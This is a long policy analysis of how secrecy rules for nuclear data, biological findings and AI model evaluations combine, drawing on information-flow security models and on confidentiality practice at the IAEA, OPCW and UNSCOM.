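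The security argument is reasonable if the delay is short. A model that finds software flaws quickly will find them in American systems, and the government wants to repair those before more people use the model. But Britain runs much of the same software and also needs time to repair it. Britain's institute also has a larger budget than CAISI and has contributed to joint work, including the Kimi K3 assessment two months earlier. If British testers start late, they have less time to catch anything the Americans missed.

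No published rule required the companies to agree, so they are free to refuse. But a firm that needs the US government's permission to export its models has good reason to comply with a request. International sharing can therefore stop without any change in the law, and a combined body that relied on voluntary access for its AI evidence could lose that evidence just as easily.

### The cryptography findings

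News of the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found spread in a similar way in December 2026. The companies told the US government first, and Britain heard from its American partner. Before the companies spoke publicly, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards.

Executive Order 14409 did not require the companies to report a mathematical discovery, and trade secret law would have let them keep it secret. They could also have published it, as cryptographers often do with new attacks. By reporting it instead, they gave the people who protect government networks a head start over attackers.

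The law cannot make that head start last, because neither trade secret rules nor US classification would stop a foreign laboratory from using its own discoveries. The companies acted as if time were limited, bringing forward their own move to the newer standards, which the findings do not affect, to the first half of 2027.

Governments outside this chain had to rely on the public statements. Because the companies and agencies would not name the affected algorithms, people began to guess. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the *Financial Times* reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, an encryption standard widely used in online finance. A central bank in a country without close intelligence ties to Washington could follow the advice to upgrade, but it could not tell from the statements which of its systems to upgrade first.

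## Who may read a report that mixes the three

A report on whether an AI model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon would fall under all three secrecy regimes. In the United States, the answers to the five questions under each regime are as follows.

| Question | Nuclear weapons data | Biological findings | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it secret? | A statute, from the moment the data exists | Usually the restraint of authors and journals | The company's precautions; classification for some government tests |
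| Who decides? | The Department of Energy | Researchers, editors and funders | The company; security agencies for classified tests |
| Who may read it? | Cleared people who need it, and foreign states with a formal agreement | Anyone, once published; approved applicants under tiered access | Staff and partners bound to confidentiality, and testers whom the company admits |
| What is the penalty for telling? | Up to life in prison | Usually a damaged reputation or lost access | A lawsuit, or up to 15 years in prison for theft |
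| How does the secrecy end? | The department declassifies the data; there is no automatic date | Publication | Publication or independent discovery; declassification for government tests |

A document that contains all three stays secret as long as its nuclear data, which is kept secret the longest. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, released its manual on marking documents in 2021. Under the manual, a writer who includes even one paragraph of Restricted Data must leave the usual declassification date off the front of the document and put the dates for the other material in a separate list of sources.

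### Restrictions add up

Someone may read a whole report only if they may read every part of it. The reader set of the whole is therefore the intersection of the reader sets of its parts:

R(whole) = R(nuclear) ∩ R(biological) ∩ R(AI)

Adding a part can shrink the reader set or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it.

American intelligence agencies mark each paragraph of a report with the countries that may receive it. Under the ODNI manual, the header of the document lists only the countries common to all the paragraphs. If one paragraph may go to Australia and Canada, and another to Canada and Japan, the whole document may go only to Canada. If the writer adds a third paragraph that only Japan may receive, no country is on all three lists, and the header becomes NOFORN, meaning "not releasable to foreign nationals". Under Intelligence Community policy guidance, no foreign government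 or international organisation may then receive the document without the consent of the agency that supplied the information, even though each paragraph on its own could go to at least one ally.

The manual also has a marking for information that officials may show to a country but not let it keep. If a document has one paragraph that Canada may keep and another that it may only look at, Canada may only look at the document as a whole. Combining paragraphs can therefore limit what readers may do with a document as well as who may read it.

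### Clearance levels and categories

Computer scientists worked out the theory behind these rules when the US military wanted people with different clearances to share one machine. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave each user a clearance level and a set of need-to-know categories, and gave each file a classification level and categories of its own. A user may open a file only if two conditions hold:

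- the user's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification; and
- the user's categories include all of the file's categories.

A higher clearance does not make up for a missing category. An official cleared to Top Secret for nuclear and AI matters may not read a Secret report that carries the categories nuclear, biological and AI, because the official lacks clearance for the biological category.

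Bell and LaPadula proved that a system that starts out secure stays secure if every new access meets both conditions. The proof still holds if managers later raise a user's clearance or lower a file's classification. Bell and LaPadula suspected that lowering a clearance or raising a classification would cause severe practical problems. A combined body would face such a problem whenever a member state fell out with the others, because that state's officials would still know what they had read after the body closed its files to them.

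A system can be secure under the theorem and still not be useful. Bell and LaPadula warned that someone could choose rules that never give users access to anything, and such a system would pass the test.

Someone with access to a secret might copy it into a file that others can read, so controlling who opens a file is also not enough. A further rule, the *-property (pronounced "star property"), deals with this. As Brewer and Nash restate it in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, a user may write to a file only if its level and categories cover those of everything the user is reading. Information can then move only towards greater secrecy. An analyst with all three parts of a threat assessment open could not write a summary for the public, even a harmless one.

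Bell (1974), in a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, exempted "trustworthy subjects" from the *-property, provided someone has shown that they will not leak information in the way the rule is meant to prevent. In Bell's model these subjects stand in for users. A combined body would need a human equivalent, an editor who reads the secret parts and writes something less secret, and its members would have to agree on who that editor should be.

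### Combining labels

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) gives a combination of secrets the least restrictive label that still covers all of them. In one example, a computer holds medical, financial and criminal records. A file that combines medical and financial information may go only where both kinds are allowed, but receiving it doesn't require permission for criminal records.

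Mathematicians call a set of labels with this property a lattice. Three categories give 2³ = 8 possible combinations, from no category to all three. If each combination can also be unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret, there are 4 × 8 = 32 labels. The order in which a committee combines the parts doesn't change the label, so adding the nuclear annex last would not let more people read the report.

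Denning assumed that a result's label depends only on what went into it. A one-word answer derived from a weapon design and a virus protocol is therefore as secret as the design and the protocol together. This assumption is safe for a computer, which cannot determine how much the word reveals. It is a serious problem for a threat assessment, because it restricts the conclusion, which is usually the part that most people need and that reveals the least. Somebody must be able to relax the label, but no one has authority over the secrets of all the states and firms involved.

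### Several owners

*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) describes labels for people who do not trust one another and have no common superior. A label names each owner of the information and lists the readers that owner accepts. Only readers whom every owner accepts may read the information. An owner can add readers to its own list at any time but cannot change another owner's list.

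Myers and Liskov illustrate this with a medical study. A trusted program removes the patients' names from their records and passes the rest to researchers, who want to analyse it with a company's statistics software. The software also draws on the company's private database, so the result has two owners. The researchers allow both themselves and the company to read it, but the company allows only itself, so the researchers may not read the result of their own study. The company then lifts its restriction on the result, without opening the rest of its database, and the researchers can read it. They may later publish it if the study has enough patients that nobody can identify an individual.

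If the label had merged the two lists, nobody could have told which owner was keeping the researchers out. A combined body would also need separate lists, and some governments already keep the necessary records. The European Commission's rules, *Creating CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET UE/EU SECRET Information*, require staff who write a classified document to record the classified sources they used, including those from other countries and international organisations, so that each supplier keeps control of its own material.

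The model relies on a computer to enforce the labels, but once a diplomat has read a report, only the diplomat can honor its label. The model also gives every owner a veto, which an owner may use for bad reasons. A firm could keep a report from its regulators by refusing to add them to its list.

### Rival firms

In the models so far, a reader's permission is fixed. But where companies compete, permission may depend on what the reader has already seen. An evaluator who has studied one AI company's training methods is a risk to that company when advising its rival.

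Banks and brokers faced this problem long before AI companies did, and in Britain the stock exchange's rules on it had the force of law. Brewer and Nash put those rules into mathematical form in 1989. They grouped competing companies into "conflict of interest classes". A new analyst may open any company's files. After opening one oil company's files, the analyst may not open another's, but may still open a bank's, because banks and oil companies do not compete.

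Brewer and Nash proved that the largest class of competing firms sets the minimum number of analysts. A body that handled the secrets of five rival AI firms would need at least five analysts, and more if their other duties clashed. In one of the paper's examples, five analysts each take a different car maker and then all choose the same oil company, so none of them may open the files of that company's competitor.

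The rule also limits what an analyst may write. An analyst who has read an oil company's files may not copy from them into a bank's files, because a colleague who handles the rival oil company might read the bank's files. If the policy applied to METR, which works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, METR would need separate staff for each company, and the two teams could not share what they learned.

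Much of the purpose of a threat assessment is to compare firms. Brewer and Nash allow this with "sanitized" data, stripped of anything that would identify a company. Sanitizing works only when there are enough companies that the remaining details don't single one out. With five AI firms, an expert could identify one from a computing power figure or a release date alone.

They also argued that Bell and LaPadula's model could not express their own policy, because fixed permissions do not record what each person has read. If an analyst fell ill, a manager could not tell from the labels whether a colleague was allowed to take over. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, replied that a lattice can enforce the policy if the designer distinguishes people from the programs that act for them. A small secretariat faces much the same practical burden either way.

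### Seventeen parties and one report

Suppose a combined body has 12 member states, A to L, and five participating firms. It produces a report in three parts. State A owns the nuclear part and has a sharing agreement only with B. A laboratory in state F owns the biological part. Firm 1 owns the AI part and keeps it from its rivals. Each owner also prepares a less sensitive version of its part, which would go below a "tear line", the point in a report after which more readers may see the text.

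| Part | Readers of the full version | Readers of the less sensitive version |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | A and B (2) | All 17 parties |
| Biological | A to F, firms 1 and 2 (8) | 12 states, firms 1 and 2 (14) |
| AI | A, C, D, E and firm 1 (5) | 12 states and firm 1 (13) |
| Whole report | A (1) | 12 states and firm 1 (13) |

Only A has permission to read the full report. B cannot read the AI part, and C, D, E and firm 1 cannot read the nuclear part. F and firm 1 each supplied a third of the report, but neither can read all of it. Nine of the 17 parties cannot read any part in full.

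The nuclear part excludes the most readers. Without it, A, C, D, E and firm 1 could all read the rest. Removing the biological part would add nobody, and removing the AI part would add only B. Because the parts have separate owners, it is also clear whose consent a new reader needs. If A accepted firm 1 as a reader of the nuclear part, firm 1 could read everything. State G would need the consent of all three owners.

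The less sensitive versions raise the number of readers from one to 13. Firms 2 to 5 still cannot read the report, because even the shorter AI part contains something firm 1 will not show its competitors. Their models may have the same fault as firm 1's, so some of the people best placed to fix it would not see the report.

The body could also make different editions for different readers. C could receive the full biological and AI parts with the shorter nuclear part, and so learn more than G. Two versions of each of the three parts allow eight possible editions. Each extra edition needs checking, and a reader who obtains two of them can compare them to see what the editors removed.

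### The risk of a leak

Each additional reader could leak the report. Suppose, for illustration, that each party has a 1% chance of leaking its copy in any year and that the parties leak independently. The chance that at least one of *n* parties leaks in a given year is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for one party and about 12% for 13. Over ten years, these risks rise to about 10% and 73%.

The comparison makes sharing look worse than it is, because the 13 parties hold only the less sensitive version. If leaking that version would do a tenth of the damage of leaking the full one, a 12% chance of a leak is about as bad as the existing 1% chance that A's full copy leaks. In return, 12 more parties can prepare for the threat. If leaking it would do half the damage, sharing adds about six times the expected damage from A's copy, and the members would need a better reason to share.

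Assuming that leaks are independent is less harmful than it may seem. If parties use the same software, one intruder may steal all their copies. Because such leaks happen together, the chance of at least one is lower than 12%. That chance cannot exceed 13%, however the leaks are related, as long as each party's own risk is 1%. But a shared weakness could expose every report the body has ever sent out, which the yearly figure for a single report does not include.

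A more serious flaw is that the calculation fixes each party's risk at 1%, when having more readers may make each of them less careful. If A has the only copy, everybody knows where a leak came from, but a leaker among 13 holders can hope to escape blame. If this doubled each party's risk to 2%, the total would rise to about 23%. If instead 12 parties had a 1% risk and one careless party had 10%, the total would be about 20%, so a body might reduce the total more by helping its least careful member than by dropping several careful ones. The calculation also counts a government as one party, though it may show its copy to hundreds of officials.

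### When harmless facts become sensitive together

The intersection rule gives the largest group that could be allowed to read a report. The proper group may be smaller, because facts that are harmless separately can be sensitive together, as the government argued in the *Progressive* case.

Suppose the less sensitive AI part mentions that an unnamed user in a certain port city asked about a virus. The biological part cites a local notice about missing laboratory samples, and the nuclear part cites a customs seizure of radioactive material at the same port. Any of the 17 parties might safely read one of these items, but the three together could reveal to the people involved that investigators have connected the events.

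Under the ODNI manual, unclassified items can become classified when combined if they reveal an association that none of them reveals alone. American officials call this classification by compilation. The Council of the EU (2013) likewise provides that a collection of classified information may need more protection than any item in it, and the Commission requires a fresh review whenever staff combine material from several sources.

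Denning's lattice cannot represent this, because in her model anyone who may receive two pieces of information separately may also receive the combination. Two public facts therefore always make a public fact, and a computer that followed her rules would pass the report about the port. Only a person who has read all three parts could spot the problem, and in the example only A may read them all. A would then decide what the other 12 readers could see, including in the parts that belong to F and firm 1.

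eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD)* also requires people with access to Restricted Data to have a document reviewed if they copy possibly classified information into it from public sources. A member of A's staff who wrote the nuclear part entirely from newspapers might still need to have it reviewed under the Energy Department's rules.

Compilation is also an easy excuse for secrecy, because a reviewer can nearly always imagine a harmful combination. To limit this, the ODNI manual requires anyone who classifies a compilation to state why the combination is secret and when its parts are not. Federal rules in the eCFR also penalize negligent misclassification of nuclear information, which seems to cover marking too much as well as too little. A combined body would need at least the manual's requirement, since its members could not inspect the combination themselves.

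### When a gap gives the answer

Leaving something out can reveal it. Denning called this an "implicit flow" and illustrated it with a short piece of code. A public number starts at 1, and a program changes it to 0 only if a secret number is 0. If the public number is still 1 when the program finishes, anyone can tell that the secret number is not 0, even though the program copied and changed nothing.

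A combined body could make the same mistake. If it assesses three AI models, publishes "no significant help with a nuclear weapon" for two of them and withholds the result for the third, readers will conclude that the third does give significant help.

Denning's rule lets a secret decide whether something appears only if everyone who can see whether it appears is entitled to know the secret. When some readers are not entitled, the body could withhold the nuclear result for every model, or give every report a closed annex of the same length, even when there is nothing to put in it. Both methods work only if the body adopts them before it knows the results. Withholding every nuclear result also keeps reassuring findings from the public, and most findings may be reassuring.

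The American ban on commenting on leaked nuclear data follows the same reasoning. If officials denied every false story, their silence about a true one would confirm it.

Even a list of permitted readers can reveal sensitive information. According to ODNI's manual, the office does not publish its list of some markings used for sharing imagery with foreign partners, because the list is sensitive for those partners. If a single paragraph conceals which government supplied it, the header may state only that the document contains foreign government information, without naming any country. Timing, which Myers and Liskov left out of their model, is harder to disguise. If a body that always reports in March has not reported by June, its members will wonder what it has found.

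### When someone must be warned

Suppose the report shows that a group is about to attack state G with a pathogen. G cannot read any of the three parts in full, and the less sensitive version is not ready. Other rules may require somebody to speak. A 2015 directive obliges US intelligence agencies to warn people who face a specific threat of being killed, seriously injured or kidnapped. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international health emergency.

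Both kinds of rule have limits, so a state that wants to stay silent can often find a lawful reason. The American directive lets an agency waive the duty to warn if a warning would unduly endanger its sources or operations, or those of a foreign government that supplied the information. The health regulations concern events that a state has assessed, which may not include a plot known only from an informant.

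A state may find it harder to share a warning that includes nuclear data. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 governs ordinary classified information and lets the head of an agency disclose it to people who would not normally qualify to receive it, if there is an imminent threat to life. The order does not override the Atomic Energy Act, and none of the Act's four routes for sending nuclear data abroad is designed for an emergency. An official who wanted to warn G could therefore be allowed to reveal an informant's report but not a detail of bomb design.

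A warning rarely needs to include the design. "Close the port on Friday" may save lives without explaining any physics. The conflict is worse for biology, because G's doctors may need to know which drugs will fail, and that may be the finding the laboratory in F was holding back. If Firm 1 names the user who asked about the virus, G's police might be able to make an arrest, but the firm may have promised its users privacy and may not trust G's police.

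Asking every owner for consent also takes time. If each of the three has a 90% chance of replying within a day, and they reply independently, the chance that all three do so is 0.9³, or about 73%, so G would still be waiting after 24 hours in more than a quarter of such emergencies. The owners could reduce the delay by agreeing beforehand that certain facts, such as a place, a date and the protective steps to take, may always go to a threatened state. But they could not remove the danger to the source, because if G closes the port on Thursday night, the group will know that somebody informed on it.

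## How existing international bodies keep the secrets of states and firms

In 1978 the United States found clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the evidence would help other countries stop or punish Pakistan, but kept it secret. Carnegie and Carson use this case to ask why governments often withhold proof that another state has broken international rules, even when they want those rules enforced.

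Carnegie and Carson's explanation is the disclosure dilemma, which arises only when a state would both gain and lose by revealing what it knows. The state gains because exposing a violation may lead others to help punish it or deter them from copying it. Carnegie and Carson call this an incrimination benefit, and they also use the term for evidence that clears the state's own name. The state loses if others change their behaviour after seeing what it knows, which they call an adaptation cost. There is no dilemma if the evidence is against the state's own ally, because the state doesn't want to publish it, or if the evidence came from a newspaper, because the state loses nothing by publishing it.

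During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy released aerial photographs of Soviet missiles, which rallied support at home and showed that Moscow had broken a pledge. But in a memorandum in March 1963, the CIA complained that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

Firms' secrets create the same problem. In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to reveal its shipyards' input costs, arguing that competitors would benefit. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting a real business secret or hiding evidence against itself.

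### A third choice besides publishing and silence

A state could publish only its conclusion, but Carnegie and Carson point out that peacekeepers who are told only that someone broke a ceasefire cannot check the claim and may suspect the accuser's motives.

Showing the raw evidence only to close allies reaches too few governments. For example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence on a nuclear programme but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

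An international body can help states share threat assessments if it has a confidentiality system, meaning rules and equipment for receiving, storing and limiting access to sensitive information. A state gives its evidence to a few of the body's officials, and the body's experts compare it with other sources. The body then publishes its conclusions without the details of the evidence.

Suppose a state gains 6 from exposing a violation but loses 10 when others adapt to the evidence it reveals. Publishing the evidence would leave it 4 worse off, so it stays silent. Now suppose an international body can preserve 80% of the benefit by publishing only a conclusion, but has a 20% chance of leaking the evidence. The state's expected gain from confiding in that body is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. Sharing is worthwhile as long as the chance of a leak is below 48%.

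Imperfect secrecy can therefore be good enough. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. The systems were still useful because they kept out most other states.

Members could avoid the dilemma by letting the body gather secrets for itself, but they rarely do. Governments regard intelligence as central to their sovereignty, and many fear that an international spy service would be used against them.

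### Evidence from 106 organisations

Carnegie and Carson collected data on how 106 international organisations handle sensitive information, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*. They found that almost half had some kind of confidentiality process. The International Monetary Fund uses three levels of secrecy for sensitive banking documents, and the International Narcotics Control Board promises to protect company secrets in data on trade in drug ingredients.

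Having a process does not mean that it works. The reviewer wanted to know how much the systems differ, what they cost and whether some suit certain organisations better. Anyone designing a new body would need the same information.

The book tests whether the systems make a difference by comparing periods before and after organisations changed their rules. Its chapter on the IAEA, *Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020), combines new data on intelligence disclosures to the Agency with an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. It finds that when the Agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

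The first result fits the theory well, although intelligence sharing is secret, so any count can include only the disclosures that have become known. The second is harder to interpret. The Agency began accepting more intelligence in the early 1990s, after the Cold War ended and inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. Carnegie and Carson think such shocks made reform possible. But some countries' interest in nuclear weapons also changed in that period, and South Africa dismantled its bombs for reasons that had little to do with how the Agency handled intelligence. Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, so a handful of decisions could affect the result. A fall in suspected facilities might also mean that states had become better at hiding them.

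The World Trade Organization is a useful comparison because trade disputes involve many industries. Carnegie and Carson found that its reforms to protect sensitive business information led governments to provide more of it and increased trade cooperation in the industries concerned. After the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia improved its protections, it also obtained American intelligence that helped it indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević.

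Protections can also weaken, as when leaks and a crisis of legitimacy led to a looser confidentiality system at the body that arbitrates disputes between foreign investors and governments.

### Knowledge that is dangerous in anyone's hands

Carnegie and Carson limit their study to national intelligence and company data. In both cases, whoever shares the secret suffers if it leaks, so a promise of confidentiality removes their main reason not to share. The promise matters less to a laboratory with a dangerous biological method, which may lose little if the method leaks and has no one to accuse.

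The theory also tolerates occasional leaks, which makes it unsuited to dangerous methods. If a few capable states see a satellite photograph, the satellite may remain useful against everyone else. But a working method for making a pathogen could do irreparable harm by reaching one small group, and it would keep working after the leak, whereas a spy can change a leaked radio frequency.

The theory partly fits AI companies. A company with evidence that a rival's model is dangerous has an incrimination benefit, so it might willingly share the evidence in confidence with an international body. If the evidence concerns its own model, the theory predicts that the company will stay silent unless disclosure would clear it of something worse.

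The United Nations has had to handle information on how to build weapons at least once. In December 2002 Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes, some of which described work on a nuclear bomb. The five permanent members of the Security Council received the full text. The ten elected members received a shorter version, and Syria, one of them, objected. The arrangement was unequal but had a clear safety reason, because the five permanent members already had nuclear weapons and knew how to build them. No similar group of states may lawfully possess biological weapons.

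The editors also removed the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq, though those names would not have helped anyone design a bomb. A Berlin newspaper soon published some of them.

The US government later exposed the bomb information itself. In 2006 it posted captured Iraqi documents on a public website, and some contained details of nuclear weapon design. IAEA officials complained privately, and the government closed the site that November after the *New York Times* asked about it.

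### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its statute forbids staff to take instructions from any government or to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information learned in their work. Under the standard inspection agreement from the early 1970s, the IAEA may ask a state only for the minimum information it needs. It may pass details of the state's facilities only to its governing board and to staff who need them. A state can keep particularly sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors may consult it.

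Routine inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency cover agreed points in a plant, and a state can refuse a particular inspector. In September 2023 Iran used this power to bar several of the Agency's most experienced inspectors. The power is meant to reassure states about who visits them, but they can also use it to exclude the people who best understand their programmes.

The Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional agreement that most members have accepted, gives inspectors access to more places. In return, the host may insist on "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others make weapons, for instance by covering equipment, but it must still let the Agency do enough for the inspection to be credible. Inspectors at plants that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges can enter the halls at short notice and check the pipework for signs of misuse,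 but they do not see inside the machines, so the Agency protects the centrifuge designs by never collecting them.

Until the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked what states declared about themselves. Its file on a state may now also contain satellite images, trade data and other governments' intelligence, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a research organisation. In February 1993 the Agency's head, Hans Blix, showed its board American satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. The board supported a special inspection. North Korea refused, and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had let a board of 35 countries see its photographs, so it evidently thought exposing North Korea was more important than keeping them secret.

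The Agency has also rejected intelligence. In early 2003 the United States gave it documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. Agency staff compared the names, dates and letterheads with other records, and Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council in March that the documents were not authentic. Staff could make this comparison only because they had the documents themselves, since a summary would have left out the details they checked.

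An accused state may not get copies of the evidence against it. In 2008 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had received much of its information on Iran's alleged weapons research only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies. Iran called the material forged. Withholding copies protected the suppliers' sources but made it harder for Iran to show which details were wrong, if any were.

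Two former Agency officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, later called the lack of a transparent process a "structural weakness" in an assessment that Jenkins quotes in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*. Hibbs (2012) noted in *Intel Inside* that specialists had changed how the inspection system worked without explaining the change to outsiders, including the Agency's own members. But in *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) considers shared intelligence critical to verifying arms control agreements, despite the risks to those who give and receive it. Without it, the Agency would depend much more on what a suspected state chose to declare. Publishing the procedure for judging intelligence would answer part of the criticism without revealing any source.

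### The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has more detailed public rules on confidentiality than the IAEA, partly because its inspectors visit ordinary chemical companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW enforces, requires it to keep secrets. Under the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state it came from says so, or if the OPCW's Director-General judges that a leak could cause damage.

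A longer policy, which the OPCW (2017) revised twenty years after adopting it, defines information very broadly. It includes false information and chemical samples, and warns that even clothes and personal belongings could become sources of information. Confidential material goes into one of three levels:

| Level | Likely effect of a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Harm to the convention, or to the interests of a state, firm or person | General reports on inspections; routine confidential letters |
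| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes; inspection plans |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples; site photographs; lists of a company's customers |

States choose the level for information they supply, and staff treat sensitive information without a label as Highly Protected until the state decides otherwise.

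At the OPCW, a document's classification level determines how carefully staff must guard it, and only people who need to know its contents may read it. But states may not use confidentiality to hide a violation, and every member has an unconditional right to certain information, whatever its level, including other members' initial and annual declarations. The intersection rule for mixed reports offers no such guarantee, because a single owner can stop everyone else from reading the report.

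Each OPCW post has a written description of the secrets its holder may see. The organisation must notify a country at least 30 days before an employee gets access to confidential information about it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that expire five years after they leave, but their general duty not to disclose has no end date. Five years may be long enough to protect information about production costs, which loses value with age, but it is short for a method of making a weapon.

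During an inspection, the host may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors must consider the host's proposals for protecting them. Inspectors can read a company's process diagrams on site and leave them locked up there. If they notice an unrelated secret by accident, they may not write it down. Their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and staff must make it less sensitive if necessary before it goes to other states.

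When an inspection follows an accusation by another member, the host may cover displays, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking for particular banned substances. A company can therefore show that a tank contains no nerve agent without revealing its product's recipe. The accusing state may send an observer if the host agrees, and is responsible for ensuring that the observer keeps what they learn confidential. No state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these protections would work in a serious dispute.

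The rules did not fully reassure the United States. When Congress put the convention into American law in 1998, it barred samples taken in the country from going abroad for analysis and let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

At the OPCW, a state's information keeps its classification level indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit, and the organisation needs the state's written consent to remove that level. It needs the same consent to declassify its own documents about that state. Declassified material still requires separate approval before release.

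If a state alleges a leak, the Director-General of the OPCW must investigate promptly. He may discipline the employee and, in a serious case, waive the employee's immunity from prosecution. A special commission hears cases involving both a state and the OPCW. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a firm that loses a valuable formula has no claim against it under the Annex.

### Leaks, thefts and disputed cases

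Carnegie and Carson found that the organisations they studied rarely leaked sensitive information. Officials attributed this to a culture that rewards discretion and to states' habit of confiding in a few named people. Smaller organisations with narrow tasks keep secrets better than large ones, so a body covering three hazards may find secrecy harder to maintain. However, officials have an interest in describing their organisations as secure, and some leaks may remain undiscovered.

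Some breaches of IAEA confidentiality are undisputed. The agency's restricted reports on Iran regularly reach journalists within hours of going to its board. These reports contain findings and measurements, but seldom anything that would identify an intelligence source. In November 2012, hackers published contact details of experts who had worked with the agency, and the agency confirmed that the details came from an old server.

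The OPCW's best-known breach of confidentiality came from its own staff. In March 2019 the organisation reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma, Syria, the previous year. Two months later an internal engineering assessment pointing to a different conclusion appeared online. An inquiry commissioned by the Director-General found in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. Their supporters considered them whistleblowers, but the Director-General said the inspectors could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. A later OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian air force. The inquiry established the breach but could not settle the scientific disagreement, which was harder for outsiders to judge because the underlying evidence was confidential.

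In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Dutch officials said they had stopped the operation in time.

### American spies among the inspectors in Iraq

The most damaging proven case involved a member state that used inspections to gather secrets for itself. In 1991 the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to remove Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments for much of its expertise and equipment. Governments lent it staff whose salaries they kept paying, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it.

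Iraq hid evidence with the help of the security services that protected its president, Saddam Hussein. Inspectors began intercepting those services' communications to find out what the services were moving. The intercepts could also help a government that wanted to find Saddam.

In January 1999 American officials told newspapers that US spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams. In March the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had also used the commission's remote monitoring system to eavesdrop on Iraq's military for years, without telling the commission. The basic account is credible because the officials, though anonymous, were confirming something that embarrassed their own government. It is less certain how much of the information was used to choose targets for the American and British bombing of December 1998. Washington denied using the inspectors to undermine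 the Iraqi government.

For years, Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying while it hid weapons from them. The accusation was true, but Iraq had also used it as an excuse. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and UNSCOM never returned. Its successor, created a year later, employed its inspectors directly as UN staff. Blix, who led it, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them information in return. This made the inspectors more independent but gave governments less incentive to help.

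None of the OPCW's three secrecy levels would have prevented the spying in Iraq. They protect documents from people without permission to read them, but the spies were legitimate members of the inspection team.

### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran has suspected the IAEA of helping its enemies since assassins began killing Iranian nuclear scientists in 2010. Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, who survived a bomb attack that year and later ran Iran's nuclear agency, told the IAEA's annual conference in 2012 that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the IAEA.

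On June 12, 2025, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV published documents it presented as proof that the Agency had given scientists' names to Israeli intelligence. Israel attacked Iran the next day and killed several scientists, including Abbasi-Davani. Klarenberg (2025), a commentator strongly hostile to Israel, repeated the allegation and added that the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had often followed Israeli orders.

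The Agency could have leaked something, but the public evidence does not establish that it did. The documents came through one side's state media just before a war, and no independent authority has authenticated them. The killings do not prove a leak either, because Israel had other ways to learn the names. The Security Council had published Abbasi-Davani's name in a sanctions list in 2007, and Israeli agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. Israel also could not have learned from a list of names where each man slept.

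Two weeks earlier, the Agency had itself reported conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential Agency documents. This accusation is more persuasive because it amounted to admitting that the Agency had failed to protect its own files.

In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the Agency, and inspectors left the country. The alleged leak was at most one of several reasons, since Iran was also angry about the bombing of its nuclear sites and the Agency's failure to condemn it. A state that wants to expel inspectors can use a claim of espionage whether or not it is true, and the Agency may be unable to disprove the claim without revealing confidential information.

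### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

Confidentiality rules may not be enough to persuade states to join an agreement. From 1995, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations to the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft included confidentiality rules, but on July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it, saying that it would "put national security and confidential business information at risk". He also argued that it would not detect cheating, and the United States worried about its effect on export controls.

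The concern about companies had some technical basis. An inspector at a chemical plant can test for a short list of banned substances. At a biotechnology company, by contrast, the most valuable possession may be a strain of microbe, and a swab could carry out enough of it to grow more. The main association of American drug companies opposed routine visits. Supporters of the protocol replied that the host would control what visitors saw. But letting the host hide more would have made violations harder to find, so meeting the first American objection would have strengthened the second.

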